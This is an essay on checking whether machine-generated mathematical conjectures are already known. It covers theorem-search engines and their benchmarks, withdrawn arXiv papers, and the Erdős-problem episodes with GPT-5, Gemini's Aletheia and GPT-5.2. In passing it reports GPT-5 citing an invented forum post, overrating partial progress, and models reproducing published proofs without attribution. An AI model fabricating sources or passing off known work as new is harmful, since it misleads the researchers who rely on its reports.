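Kurgan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TheoremGraph*, paired Lean declarations with their nearest neighbours among arXiv theorems and asked GPT-5.4 whether each pair matched, counting special cases and generalisations as matches. It accepted 87% of the pairs with a similarity of at least 0.9. In a pilot sample, it accepted 23% of those between 0.7 and 0.8, and 2% of those between 0.6 and 0.7. These cut-offs apply only to the embedding model used in the study.

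TheoremSearch holds 9.2 million statements, 99.5% of them from arXiv, which began in 1991. Matlas holds 8.07 million, from 435,000 journal papers dated 1826 to 2025 and 1,900 textbooks, but its coverage of those years is patchy. Ju and colleagues chose its 180 journals by counting how often the proceedings of the International Congress of Mathematicians cited their papers from 2007 to 2021, so a journal that closed before 2007 could not qualify, however important. They also obtained only some of the papers from the chosen journals, and 1,900 of the 3,300 textbooks on their list.

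### How often the right theorem turns up

To test TheoremSearch, Alexander and colleagues asked three mathematicians to describe theorems from memory, without seeing the engine's own descriptions. This gave 111 queries. A language model and a second mathematician checked each query against its target theorem, which had to be in the index.

| Tool | Right theorem ranked first | Right theorem in top 20 | Right paper in top 20 |
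|---|---|---|---|
| TheoremSearch | 17.1% | 45.0% | 56.8% |
| TheoremSearch with a second ranking model | 18.9% | 45.0% | 63.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro with web search | 17.1% | 27.0% | not given |
| ChatGPT 5.2 with web search | 11.7% | 19.8% | not given |
| Google, limited to arXiv | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 37.8% |
| arXiv's own search | cannot return theorems | cannot return theorems | 2.7% |

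TheoremSearch found the right theorem for 50 queries, against 30 for Gemini and 22 for ChatGPT. Gemini put the right theorem first just as often, so TheoremSearch's advantage comes from the results below first place. Gemini tended to list several theorems from one paper, and its 20 results came from about 11 papers on average, compared with 17 for TheoremSearch. The grading was also strict with the language models, because a correct theorem with the wrong number counted as a miss even though a screener would accept it.

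The test barely covers the subjects that most conjecture generators work on. Of the 65 papers containing the target theorems, 47 were mainly in algebraic geometry, and only one each in combinatorics and number theory.

Plain-language descriptions worked much better than raw LaTeX in the published comparison, which found 25.2% of the theorems in the top 20 results with descriptions and 9.0% with LaTeX. But the comparison used only the smallest embedding model, Gemma 0.3B. A larger model may handle LaTeX better, so the gain for the deployed engine is unknown.

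Better descriptions also helped. In a smaller index of 7,356 algebraic geometry statements, the top-20 score rose from 73.7% with descriptions by DeepSeek V3.1 to 84.2% with descriptions by Claude Opus 4.5. Both scores are far above 45.0%, presumably in part because a small index contains fewer near misses.

Ju and colleagues published no retrieval scores for Matlas, no test set and no comparison with other tools. They mention that an early version helped an AI agent find a key result for settling an open conjecture. This one success is encouraging, but they don't report how often Matlas failed to help.

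A later test by the group behind TheoremSearch had a very different result, with open web search outperforming the group's own theorem index. Kurgan and colleagues took 149 passages from recent papers, removed a citation to a named theorem from each, and asked language models to recover it. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified the exact theorem in 57.0% of cases with web search. With the theorem index, the figure was 18.1%, or 28.9% when the model could also follow links between theorems. ChatGPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also did best with web search.

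Kurgan and colleagues point out that the comparison favours web search, because a model could search for a sentence from the passage, find the original paper and read the missing citation there. A newly generated conjecture has no original paper, so I would not expect web search to have the same advantage in screening. Neither test shows which tool is better for screening, so it makes sense to use both.

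### Related theorems that don't fit

Search results often include real theorems on the right topic that don't settle the question. Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Re²Math*, measured this on 200 places in research proofs where the author had cited an outside result. They gave a language model the setting and the last few steps before the citation, and asked it to find a published theorem that would justify the next step. The model could send one query to Google Scholar and open one of the top 20 results. Any suitable theorem counted, even if the proof's author had cited a different one.

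Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the seven models, with 14 successes in 200 cases (7.0%). The other six scored between 1.0% and 3.5%. The source the author had cited appeared among the 20 search results in at most 10.5% of cases. Grok 4 returned a statement that its source supported in 83 cases (41.5%), but only 7 of those statements were enough for the proof. The others could need a hypothesis that the proof did not supply, or have too weak a conclusion. The models also had trouble reading the sources, since the best score was 9 out of 71 (12.7%) even when they received the cited source directly.

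This task is harder than screening, because the model must first work out which theorem it needs, whereas a screener already has the statement. The model was also limited to one query and one source, and newer models may do better. Still, a model can find a real theorem that doesn't fit, which is a good reason to check every hypothesis before recording a match.

The results also show that a known fact usually has more than one source. Of Claude's 14 successes, 13 came from a work that the author had not cited. A human check confirmed 39 of 42 such successes across all seven models.

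### AViD's withdrawn papers

Authors sometimes withdraw a paper from arXiv because they learn that someone else had already proved the result. These papers make a good test for a literature search, since the authors themselves have confirmed the duplication. Porto used them to test AViD:

- A search for withdrawn mathematics papers returned about 2,600.
- Porto matched the withdrawal comments against 23 text patterns, such as "result was already known". This left 33 candidates.
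- Of these, 26 had source files in which AViD's parser could find at least one theorem. The other seven used formats it could not read.
- Only 12 of the 26 comments named the earlier work. The other 14 just stated that the result was known.

Porto looked up the 12 earlier works by exact name in two indexes, TheoremSearch and Matlas, without success. Most of these works date from before 1991.

AViD's full pipeline also found no earlier source for any of the four withdrawn papers with faithful Lean translations. For the 2016 paper that repeated a result of Hardy and Littlewood, the search returned a relevant work, but that work contained a different theorem, which the 2016 author had already credited to someone else.

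Porto concludes that the 12 works are missing from both indexes. The name search is weaker evidence for this than Porto suggests, because both engines rank statements by their mathematical content. A query made of names and a title could miss a work that is in the index. At least one of the 12 has an arXiv identifier, and Alexander and colleagues believe they have most of the theorems on arXiv, so one might have expected the search to find it. Searching for the content of each theorem in several wordings would have been a better test. Poor coverage is still the most likely explanation, because an index built almost entirely from arXiv will lack most older papers, and Matlas has only some of them.

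Repeating the study would be difficult because arXiv deletes a paper's source files when the author withdraws it. Porto found no source files left for a random sample of 25 withdrawn papers. Anyone building a similar test needs to save the files before the papers are withdrawn.

### The recall ceiling

A literature search can recognise a known statement only if three things go right. The index must contain the result, the engine must return it, and the judge must recognise it. Let c be the share of known statements that are in the index, h the share of those that the engine returns, and j the share of the returned ones that the judge recognises. Then

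recall = c × h × j.

For example, if c = 0.6, h = 0.45 and j = 0.9, recall is about 0.24. A perfect engine and a perfect judge would raise it only to 0.6, the value of c, which is the recall ceiling. The 45.0% score for TheoremSearch estimates only h, because every target theorem in that test was in the index.

If the 12 earlier works are missing, c and recall are both 0 for this set, and changing the similarity threshold or the judge cannot raise recall.

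Porto looked only for the original works, so the ceiling for a generator's output may be above zero. The index could contain the same result in another source, such as a textbook that states a 1928 theorem and was published before the cut-off date.

Withdrawn papers are also an unusually hard sample, because their authors had missed the earlier result, and so presumably had anyone who read a draft. The ceiling should be much higher for a generator that repeats textbook theorems. The sample is small, too. Even if the indexes held 22% of such works, a random sample of 12 would include no indexed work about one time in twenty.

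Porto also tried a simpler method that scored papers only by how similar the text of their statements was to that of other statements, with no Lean translation or judge. If the method worked, withdrawn papers should have scored higher than the controls. On 37 papers, a Mann–Whitney test, which checks whether one group's scores tend to rank above the other's, gave p = 0.854. If the two groups did not differ, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 85% of the time.

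This result provides no evidence that the method works and little evidence that it can't. The sample was small and uneven, and controls were about twice as likely as withdrawn papers to drop out because the program could not extract a statement. Porto does not report how large an effect the test could have detected. If the earlier works were missing from the indexes, the withdrawn papers also had nothing to match.

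### Two kinds of false match

A large index may contain the paper under review. For three of the seven papers that Porto tested, the search returned the paper itself, and the judge labelled it as a duplicate or special case. An early version of the text-similarity method had looked successful because most of its strong matches were also papers matched with themselves.

The remedy is to exclude the paper by its identifier, along with its other versions. An arXiv number won't catch the journal version, so the filter should also compare titles and authors. The filter must also cover every search tool. Porto had fixed the problem in one part of AViD while it continued in another. For generated conjectures, the screener should exclude any paper, repository or web page that contains the generator's own output.

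The other kind of false match is a later paper. For example, AViD identified a 2018 paper as the source of a 2012 result. Porto added a date check that discards any candidate dated after the paper under review. The check uses the year and month in the identifier for arXiv papers and the publication year for Matlas entries. It keeps undated candidates and counts them separately.

A preprint from 2011 may appear in a journal in 2014, and a filter that uses only the journal date would wrongly discard it as a source for a 2012 result. The month alone is also too coarse when several groups prove the same thing within days, so close cases need the full submission date. I would also keep later papers as leads, because a 2018 paper that states an old theorem may well cite the original.

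### A search routine

It helps to begin by assuming that the statement is known. *pAI/MSc* (2026) describes a literature agent with this attitude, whose job is to find evidence against a claim of novelty. It labels each claim open, partial, known or equivalent to something known. A person can work the same way. Take the TxGraffiti conjecture that α ≤ μ in every regular graph with at least one edge:

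1. Write the statement in several ways, in full sentences and with every new term defined. Another version is "a regular graph has a matching at least as large as any independent set". One-word or two-word queries work badly in TheoremSearch, which repeats them automatically to strengthen the signal.
2. Search for a more general form. If δ is the smallest number of edges at any vertex and Δ the largest, then δα ≤ Δμ in every graph. In a regular graph δ = Δ, which gives the conjecture. A paper with this theorem might never use the word "regular".
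3. Search for special cases, such as graphs with three edges at every vertex. A proof for these would not settle the conjecture, but the paper may cite or conjecture the general result. A counterexample would refute it.
4. Try older and alternative terms. Some authors call the independence number the stability number, and the matching number the edge independence number. Other disguises can be much harder to see through.
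5. Follow citations in both directions. Read the references of the closest matches, then look at the later papers that cite them.
6. Use more than one kind of tool. Besides the theorem indexes, try a language model with web search, which is how GPT-5 found earlier solutions to some Erdős problems. For older papers, try the review databases MathSciNet and zbMATH, which list papers and not individual theorems.
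7. Ask a specialist about any statement that still seems new and worth pursuing.

A short proof is worth looking for before searching the literature. The general inequality in the second step follows from the earlier edge count for regular graphs, combined with a version of Hall's theorem that allows some vertices to stay unmatched. Someone who finds this argument also learns which terms to search for.

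The wording of a query makes a large difference. In another experiment by Kurgan and colleagues, language models searched the same index for the earlier results that a theorem's proof relied on, with six queries each. The small model Qwen3-8B found about 4% of these results, and GPT-5.5 found 26.4%. Even after training raised Qwen3-8B's score to 7.9%, its queries described the topic sensibly but rarely described the exact theorem it needed.

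Citation chasing, which adds results one citation away from those already found, raised the trained model's score from 7.9% to 13.4%. It also increased the number of candidates from about 60 to 115, so some of the gain came from the longer list. The experiment concerned supporting results rather than duplicates, but following citations from a near miss can also lead to a duplicate.

If a search for the whole statement finds nothing, a search for part of it may work. One TheoremSearch user looking for a reference for a fact in algebraic geometry realised that it followed from a known theorem and a small lemma. A search for the lemma immediately returned a more general version. Under the labelling rule given earlier, a screener could then mark the original statement as known if the whole derivation fits into ten lines.

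Specialists are expensive, but software doesn't replace them yet. In *Mathematical Discovery in the Wild*, Acuaviva and Acuaviva (2026) limited their project on AI-generated proofs to Banach space theory because checking the output required someone who knew the definitions, the cited results and the field's literature.

The last step is to record the search. Besides the indexes and the date, which the labelling rule already requires, the record should give the exact queries, any date filters, the number of results read for each query, and the closest matches with the reason for rejecting each. Without these details, readers can't tell whether "no match found" followed one hurried query or a week of searching. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a study of mathematics that OpenAI released in October 2026, is unusually open about the limits of its searches. It states that its comparisons with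 earlier work are not exhaustive, and that for some entries they rely on a few retrieved sources and the model's existing knowledge, with no fresh search.

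## What the Erdős problems showed about results listed as open

A careful search can miss a solution that has been in print for decades. The best-documented cases come from the problems of Paul Erdős (1913–1996), a Hungarian mathematician who wrote more than 1,500 papers and posed questions in many of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began collecting these questions on a website in 2023. Each problem has a number, a page with references and a status such as "open" or "solved". Visitors have been able to leave comments since August 2025.

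The "open" label was unreliable long before people used language models on the Erdős problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026), Bloom changed 111 problems from open to solved between January 2024 and August 2025, and some of those solutions were already years old. Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, had worked on problem 490 as a graduate student and recommended it to other students before finding a 1976 paper that solved it.

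### The claims of October 2025

The site listed problem 339 as open, but GPT-5 Pro found that other mathematicians had solved it 20 years earlier. Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, reported this in a post on 12 October 2025.

The problem is about sets of whole numbers for which every sufficiently large number is a sum of at most r members. The squares are such a set with r = 4. Erdős and Ronald Graham asked whether the sums of exactly r different members must make up a positive proportion of the whole numbers. Sawhney gave the model a screenshot of the problem's page, and its first answer contained the reference.

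Sawhney then went through the rest of the open problems with Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI. On 17 October Sellke posted the numbers of ten problems listed as open on the site, saying that they had found solutions with GPT-5. He meant that the model had located the solutions in published papers. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" Erdős problems. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he personally knew of no solution. Weil deleted his announcement.

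Bubeck's original post was accurate. The mistake came from reading "listed as open" as "unsolved", and the website would have seemed to confirm Weil's claim to anyone who checked it there. The labelling rule keeps "no match found" separate from "new" to prevent the same mistake with screened conjectures.

### How the GPT-5 searches worked

In November, Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, including Weil, gave a fuller account in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). They describe the ten solutions as previously published, and they call a problem "open" if, roughly, at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and not found one, which is a little stricter than Bloom's definition. On 31 October 2025, 685 of the site's 1,105 problems had that status.

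Sawhney and Sellke gave GPT-5 a link to each open problem or a screenshot of its page. They used the same prompt for every problem, telling the model to search the internet for a solution or partial progress even though the website listed the problem as open. They ran many queries in parallel, used GPT-5 again to filter the answers, and then checked the references themselves.

Besides the ten solutions, they report noteworthy partial results for ten problems and a misprint in the statement of problem 1041. (The October count of eleven partial results probably included the misprint.) For problem 750, the model found a theorem about a slightly different question and supplied the short step connecting it to the problem. A reviewer could record such a match as a known result under the ten-line labelling rule.

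The references were generally accurate, and Sawhney and Sellke saw no case in which GPT-5 pretended to have found a correct one, though it sometimes overrated partial progress. This is good evidence that the matches it reported were worth checking, but the precision of the search is unknown because Sawhney and Sellke do not say how many candidates they rejected.

GPT-5's search clearly missed some published solutions. A later study by Google DeepMind found solutions to problems 333, 591 and 705, published in 1977, 2010 and 2000 respectively. All three problems have lower numbers than problem 1079, which was on Sellke's list, so they were almost certainly on the website when GPT-5 searched it.

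### What a failed search is worth

After the October searches, Bloom and Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, started posting failed searches too. Bubeck and colleagues call such a post a "soft certificate" that a published solution is unlikely to exist.

The value of such a certificate depends on the recall of the search. Suppose 20 of 100 problems listed as open have published solutions. A search that finds half of those solutions leaves 90 problems, 10 of which still have published solutions, so a failed search lowers the chance that a problem has one from 20% to about 11%. With 90% recall, the chance would fall to about 2%. Nobody has measured the recall of these searches on problems of this kind. Repeating the search with a similar model may add little, because both models can miss the same paper for the same reason.

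A model can also reproduce a published proof without citing its source. Bubeck and colleagues include an example from the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan, who had wondered about a question for years but never published it. In terms of graphs, the question is how few graphs on the same n vertices are needed so that every group of two or more vertices contains an odd number of edges from at least one of the graphs. One graph isn't enough for n = 4, because it would have to contain the edge between every pair of vertices, and the group of all four vertices would then contain six edges, which is even.

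GPT-5 first gave Guruswami and Gopalan faulty arguments that the answer was about n, and cited an invented post on a question-and-answer site. When they challenged it, the model produced a correct and elegant proof that at least n/2 graphs, rounded down, are necessary. Guruswami and Gopalan then showed that this number is also enough. They were excited to have an exact answer until they learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result almost three years earlier. GPT-5's proof of the lower bound was the same as Alon's.

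A fresh query that only asked GPT-5 Pro for information about the question returned Alon's paper. The two researchers already knew of the paper, so this was not a blind test, but the precaution takes little effort. After a model helps to prove a statement, researchers should ask it in a new session who proved the statement first.

### Gemini's attempt at 700 open problems

Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, describe the DeepMind study, which ran from 2 to 9 December 2025. They gave 700 problems that were still marked open to Aletheia, an agent built on the language model Gemini Deep Think. Aletheia writes a solution in ordinary mathematical prose and has a component that checks it. The numbers fell quickly:

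- The checker passed 212 of the 700 answers as possibly correct.
- Mathematicians could grade 200 of those as right or wrong. The other 12 were ambiguous, for example because the question was open-ended.
- Of the 200, 137 (68.5%) had fundamental errors and 63 (31.5%) were technically correct.
- Only 13 of the 63 answered the question that Erdős had meant to ask.

The other 50 correct answers solved a version of the problem that nobody had intended, and that version was often trivial. In most cases Aletheia had read a technical term differently from Bloom's site. In others the statement was missing a condition, either on the website or in Erdős's own paper. For Problem 75, the site had copied Erdős's text accurately, but the text itself was wrong. So about 79% of the technically correct answers had little value, although their proofs were valid.

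Aletheia's success rate may be higher than 13 in 700. Nobody graded the 488 answers that its checker rejected, and some of them may have been right. The first human graders may also have rejected good answers, because most were not specialists in the relevant fields and they worked fast to narrow the remaining answers to 27 candidates for the experts.

Reports of the study disagree about how many of the 13 were new. Some give 5 new and 8 known, others 4 and 9. Both are correct for different versions of the paper:

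| Type of result | First version | After 5 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparently new solution to the whole problem | 652, 1051 | 652, 1051 |
| Apparently new solution to one part | 654, 935, 1040 | 654, 1040 |
| Aletheia's own solution, but an earlier one exists | 397, 659, 1089 | 397, 659, 935, 1089 |
| Published solution that Aletheia found | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 | 333, 591, 705, 992, 1105 |
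| **New / known** | **5 / 8** | **4 / 9** |

The change concerns problem 935, which is about the "powerful part" of a number, meaning what remains after removing every prime factor that occurs only once. The powerful part of 720 = 2⁴·3²·5 is 144. One question in the problem is whether the powerful part of n(n + 1)(n + 2) can be arbitrarily many times larger than n². Aletheia chose n so that n is 8 times a square and n + 1 is a square, so both numbers count in full toward the powerful part. The smallest case is 8·9·10 = 720, whose powerful part, 144, is 2.25 times 8². Aletheia then showed that n + 2 can be divisible by arbitrarily large squares, so the ratio has no upper limit.

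After the paper appeared, Wouter van Doorn, a frequent contributor to Bloom's site, noticed that problem 367 is almost the same question. He had posted the same construction in a comment there on 20 November 2025, twelve days before the DeepMind run began. Feng and colleagues checked the logs and found that Aletheia had not opened that page, and the comment was too recent to be in the base model's training data. They reclassified the result as "independent rediscovery". Under the labelling rule the result was known, because the comment was public before the cut-off date.

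The count of 4 could arguably be lowered further. Feng and colleagues say that problem 652 follows by "immediate reduction" from published results, so a reviewer with a ten-line limit might label it known too. They say some of the original five are at the level of exercises for graduate students who know the literature. They also think it highly plausible that mathematicians had already found the remaining solutions and not bothered to publish them. That is a guess, but it is supported by the fall in their count of new solutions, from nine to five by the time of publication and then to four. They attribute the drop before publication to sorting out the literature, not to errors in the proofs.

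Aletheia located five of the eight previous solutions that the first version's abstract says the study identified in the literature. For the other three, it wrote its own proof and people found the earlier source, so the abstract makes Aletheia sound better at searching than it was. After the correction, Aletheia had produced eight proofs without pointing to an earlier solution, and four of them were rediscoveries. A proof without such a citation was therefore as likely to be a rediscovery as to be new, although eight cases are too few to estimate the share precisely.

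Checking the literature and the intended meaning took the team longer than any other step, including checking the proofs.

### Counts from the community wiki

Tao started a wiki to keep track of what AI tools had contributed to the Erdős problems. On 30 June 2026 it listed:

- 57 problems under standalone AI work;
- 24 problems for which an AI tool had produced a solution and someone afterwards found comparable literature;
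- 77 problems under literature search.

If the first two lists are separate, AI tools had produced results on 81 problems, and comparable literature turned up for 24 of them, or about 30%. An overlap of two or three problems would hardly change that share. If all 24 also appeared among the 57, it would reach its maximum of 42%.

The 30% may overstate how many contributions were already known. Some contributions settle only one part of a problem, and that part can be new even if the rest is not. "Comparable" literature may contain a very similar theorem rather than the same one. A reviewer who applied the ten-line rule to each of the 24 might decide that some were new.

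However, the share is more likely to rise than to fall over time for the solutions already on the list. People had had five months to look for earlier versions of a January solution, but a solution from late June had received almost no scrutiny. The DeepMind results belong to the same body of work, so their 50% is not independent confirmation.

The 77 entries in the third list may not all be complete solutions that AI tools found in old papers, because a literature search can also end with partial progress, as it did for ten problems in the GPT-5 study. Scientific American reported, citing Tao's page, that AI tools had helped move about 100 problems into the solved column since October, mostly through a kind of enhanced literature search.

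Experts can classify the same problem inconsistently, even within one paper. Feng and colleagues name problem 281 among those where an announced AI solution turned out to be redundant with the literature, but they also list it among the autonomous solutions in a table that they say leaves out rediscoveries.

Newer figures exist only for the site as a whole. Quanta Magazine lists 565 solved and 652 open problems on 3 August 2026, compared with 483 solved out of 1,179 when Feng and colleagues wrote their paper. These totals don't separate old solutions from new ones, and Bloom added problems between the two counts.

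Some of the problems listed as open certainly were. The unit distance problem, which Erdős posed in 1946, asks how many times the same distance can occur among n points in the plane. OpenAI announced a counterexample to his conjecture on 20 May 2026. Mathematicians had generally believed the conjecture, and nine of them examined the proof for a companion paper. An earlier counterexample to such a famous conjecture would have been very hard to overlook. An "open" label is much more trustworthy when many specialists have worked on the problem than when one person has searched the literature.

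People who build test sets for AI systems now face the same uncertainty. Epoch AI (2026) selected 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026 and reported that people or AI systems had solved 17 of them by 29 October. It also reported that every model it had evaluated had a published knowledge cutoff earlier than any of these solutions. The models therefore could not have memorised the new solutions in training, but they could still have learned a solution from a forgotten paper published in, say, 1970.

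*OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, had to remove a group theory question because the answer was already in the literature. It also rejected a version of Vaught's conjecture, a well-known open problem in logic, because that version follows trivially from the continuum hypothesis, a common extra assumption that the usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. The rejected version says that a certain count is either at most the number of whole numbers or equal to the number of real numbers, and the continuum hypothesis says that no size lies between those two. Logicians care about a sharper form of the conjecture, which the continuum hypothesis does not settle.

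### From problem 333 to problem 728

Two claims made within two weeks of each other show what a dedicated search adds. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a student at the University of Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and Liam Price had obtained from GPT-5.2. He wrote that "to the best of our knowledge" this was the first Erdős problem that a language model had resolved entirely on its own and that no human had resolved before.

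A few hours later a user called KoishiChan pointed out that the answer followed from a 1977 paper by Erdős and Donald Newman. Aletheia had found that paper earlier in the month, but the DeepMind team was holding back its results until it had checked them all. Barreto admitted the mistake, said it was the second time this had happened to him, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

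By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had a solution to problem 728. The problem is to determine how large a + b − n can be when a!·b! divides n!·(a + b − n)!. For example, if a = 5, b = 3 and n = 6, then 5!·3! = 720 divides 6!·2! = 1,440, and a + b − n is 2.

As literally stated, the problem has a trivial answer. If a = n, both products equal n!·b!, so the gap can be any number b. The site's contributors therefore had to work out what Erdős and his co-authors had probably meant, and they settled on a version that keeps a and b below n by a fixed proportion. For that version, GPT-5.2 Pro and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, showed that the gap can be about as large as any chosen multiple of log n, for infinitely many n.

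Sothanaphan (2026), in *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728*, translated the Lean proof into ordinary mathematics and set out how it relates to earlier work. KoishiChan, who had caught the mistake about problem 333, searched the literature, and Tao found further sources. Two of the closest were:

- **A problem that Erdős published in a Swiss journal.** It makes the stronger demand that a!·b! divide n! alone. Erdős showed that a + b can then exceed n by at most a constant multiple of log n.
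- **A paper by Carl Pomerance.** For any fixed k, it shows that n + k divides the central binomial coefficient (2n)!/(n!)² for almost all n. The proof of problem 728 uses similar ideas, but k grows with n and the divisor is a more complicated expression.

Tao wrote that, to the best of the contributors' knowledge, the result was "not replicated in existing literature", but that they had found similar results with similar proofs. He also noted that the AI had received some feedback after its first attempt, and that the problem was the one the site's community had reconstructed.

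Barreto had used almost the same hedge for problem 333, so the wording alone did not make a claim reliable. For problem 728, the contributors had fixed the exact statement, named people had searched for earlier proofs, and the write-up explained why the closest results did not settle the problem. A reader could check the claim or try to extend the search. A screener could record it as "no earlier proof found as of 27 January 2026", the date of Sothanaphan's write-up, and list those closest results. Quanta Magazine still knew of no earlier proof in August.

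The claim covers the theorem but not the method. After Sothanaphan's first version appeared, Pomerance extended his earlier work and obtained similar results. Barreto, also a co-author of the DeepMind study, stresses that the AI's argument closely follows earlier human ones.

### What carries over to generated conjectures

The GPT-5 prompt should transfer well because, like the search routine above, it assumes the statement is already known. Barreto and Price found that GPT-5.2 made little progress on a problem if they told it that nobody knew the answer, so presenting a conjecture as new might also discourage a search. This is an inference from how the model behaved on proofs, and nobody has tested it on searches.

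These rates can't be applied directly to machine-generated conjectures. The 30% applies to problems that a person thought worth asking, whose solutions Bloom had not found in the literature, and that an AI tool then solved. A generator's raw output has passed none of these filters, so its share of known results could be much higher or much lower.

Erdős problems are also easier to trace in the literature than generated conjectures. The page for problem 339 names the paper that posed it, a 100-page list of problems with roughly 700 citations. Checking all the citations would take a person a very long time, but they give a search a starting point, and later authors who solve such a problem often mention Erdős. A generated conjecture has no original paper, citations or customary name. When o3 rediscovered Njåstad's theorem on alpha-open sets, for instance, nothing in its output pointed to the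 1965 paper.

GPT-5 found the paper that solves problem 515, on integrals along a path to infinity, even though the paper mentions neither Erdős nor his question. This is encouraging for generated conjectures, since the model must have matched the mathematics and not the name. But GPT-5 also had the problem's page, including any references and comments on it. To find out how much these helped, someone could take the problems whose old solutions have since been found, remove every reference to Erdős, restate them in the style of a conjecture generator and repeat the searches.

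Generated conjectures also attract less interest from specialists than problems on the Erdős site. The claim about problem 333 lasted a few hours because specialists read the site, and van Doorn recognised the solution to problem 935 because it was his own. Nobody reads thousands of machine-generated inequalities that attentively. If a screen wrongly passes one as new, the error may stand until someone tries to publish the inequality, so the screener has to arrange for a specialist to read it.

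Interpretation is less of a problem for generated conjectures than it was for Erdős's. Much of the DeepMind team's work went into deciding what Erdős had meant, whereas the inequality printed by a program such as TxGraffiti is itself the conjecture. If a missing condition makes it trivial, the screener can label it trivial. When a language model writes a conjecture in prose, someone still has to settle the definitions before searching, since a search for the wrong version of the statement can miss the paper that proves the right one.

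## Obscure sources and disguised restatements

Some known results are hard to find because of where they were published or how they were worded. The table pairs later statements with the earlier results or definitions behind them.

| Disguise | Later wording | Earlier wording |
|---|---|---|
| Side comment, with the main work in German | Does the set where a monic polynomial has absolute value at most 1 always have a projection of length at most 2? | "we obtain a lemniscate domain with b > 2.386" |
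| Remark in passing | How many points in d dimensions force n different distances? | How large can a set with at most s different distances be? |
| Competition problem | Are there only finitely many ways for two products of central binomial coefficients to be equal? | Prove that infinitely many such products have the ratio 2012. |
| More general theorem | Does a power of 1/f have a finite integral along some path to infinity? | Integrals of e^(−F) for subharmonic F |
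| Another field's vocabulary | α-ratio cover | Approximate Pareto set |
| New name | Almost no whole numbers are refactorable. | Tau numbers have density zero. |
| Transformed formula | e = 3 − 1/(4 − 2/(5 − 3/(6 − …))) | e = 1 + 1/1! + 1/2! + 1/3! + … |

The first four are Erdős problems. Feng and colleagues suggest that AI systems keep rediscovering such results because the solutions are so simple that nobody would have noticed them if a person had found them. That would also explain why the originals often appear in remarks and exercises.

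### Side comments and remarks

Problem 1043 comes from a 1958 paper with 15 other problems. Pommerenke settled several of them in 1961, including this one, but the answer is the half-sentence in the table. It takes some decoding:

1. A lemniscate domain here is the set where a monic polynomial (one with leading coefficient 1) has absolute value at most 1.
2. The number b is the length of the set's shortest projection onto a line.
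3. Pommerenke gets the example from a "5-Stern", a five-pointed star in his 1959 paper, which is in German and contains most of the work.
4. Since 2.386 is greater than 2, every projection of this set is too long, so the answer to the question is no.

The comment appears between two theorems. According to Bubeck and colleagues, many readers and the MathSciNet reviewer overlooked it. An index of labelled theorems would probably omit it too. To catch it, a checker has to read the full paper, in whatever language it is written. GPT-5 did this, then translated the German proofs so that Sawhney and Sellke could verify them.

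Bannai and Bannai answered Problem 1089 in part (ii) of a remark in a 1981 paper, apparently without knowing that Erdős had posed it. Erdős asked for the smallest number g such that any g points in d-dimensional space determine at least n different distances. He also asked whether g/dⁿ⁻¹ approaches a limit as d grows. Bannai and Bannai were studying s-distance sets, which are sets of points with at most s different distances between them.

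To restate the problem in terms of s-distance sets, let s = n − 1 and let M be the size of the largest set of points in d dimensions with only s distinct distances. Any M + 1 points determine at least n distances, so g = M + 1. For n = 2, the largest set with a single distance is an equilateral triangle in the plane, a regular tetrahedron in space, and d + 1 points in general, so g = d + 2. For any n, M lies between the binomial coefficients (d + 1 choose s) and (d + s choose s). Both grow like dˢ/s! as d increases, so g/dⁿ⁻¹ tends to 1/(n − 1)!.

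Questions about the smallest number that forces something usually have a counterpart about the largest example without it, and a screener should search for both. For example, a search for "points that force n distances" might miss a paper on the largest point sets without n distances.

Aletheia solved problem 1089 without opening the 1981 paper, but a 1983 sequel appears many times in its log, and its proof cites that sequel for the upper bound. Feng and colleagues think this is very likely "subconscious" plagiarism, in which a model reproduces something from its training without attribution. Searching the log can rule out copying from a page the model opened, but not copying from training data.

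A source can also predate the question it answers. In 1947 Marshall Hall mentioned in passing an example that refutes problem 707, decades before Erdős posed it. The paper by Erdős and Newman that settles problem 333 is likewise older than the problem. Following citations forward from the paper that posed the question would miss both. A screener should set no earliest date for the search, and should look for counterexamples as well as theorems, because a refutation may appear in print only as an example.

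Some sources are outside the journals. The goal of Problem 659 is to find n points in the plane with unusually few different distances overall, such that any four of the points still determine at least three. A 2014 blog post by Adam Sheffer contains most of a solution that he found with Ben Lund. Their argument omits the case where the four points are corners of a regular pentagon. Aletheia ruled out that case in one line, because the squared distances in its point set are whole numbers, while the ratio of a pentagon's squared side to its squared diagonal is irrational. If the same line works for the points in the blog post, the result counts as known under the ten-line rule. Theorem indexes rarely cover blogs, so finding the post takes a web search.

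### The Chinese selection test

Problem 397 is about the central binomial coefficients xₙ = (2n)!/(n!)², which begin 2, 6, 20, 70. Erdős and Graham asked whether only finitely many products of different coefficients are equal to each other. Aletheia found an infinite family of equal products. For every k ≥ 3, these two sets of indices have the same product:

- k, 2k − 2 and 8k² − 8k + 2
- k − 1, 2k and 8k² − 8k + 1

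For k = 3, the sets are {3, 4, 50} and {2, 6, 49}. The proof uses only the ratio of neighbouring coefficients, xₙ/xₙ₋₁ = 2(2n − 1)/n. This gives x₅₀/x₄₉ = 99/25, and x₃x₄/(x₂x₆) = 1,400/5,544 = 25/99, so their product is 1.

Later someone noticed a problem from the 2012 test for choosing China's team for the International Mathematical Olympiad. *China Team Selection Test 2012*, a transcript by the forum users yunxiu and littletush, gives it as Problem 3 of the first day. Contestants had to prove that infinitely many pairs of disjoint finite sets A and B satisfy

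(product of xᵢ for i in A) / (product of xⱼ for j in B) = 2012.

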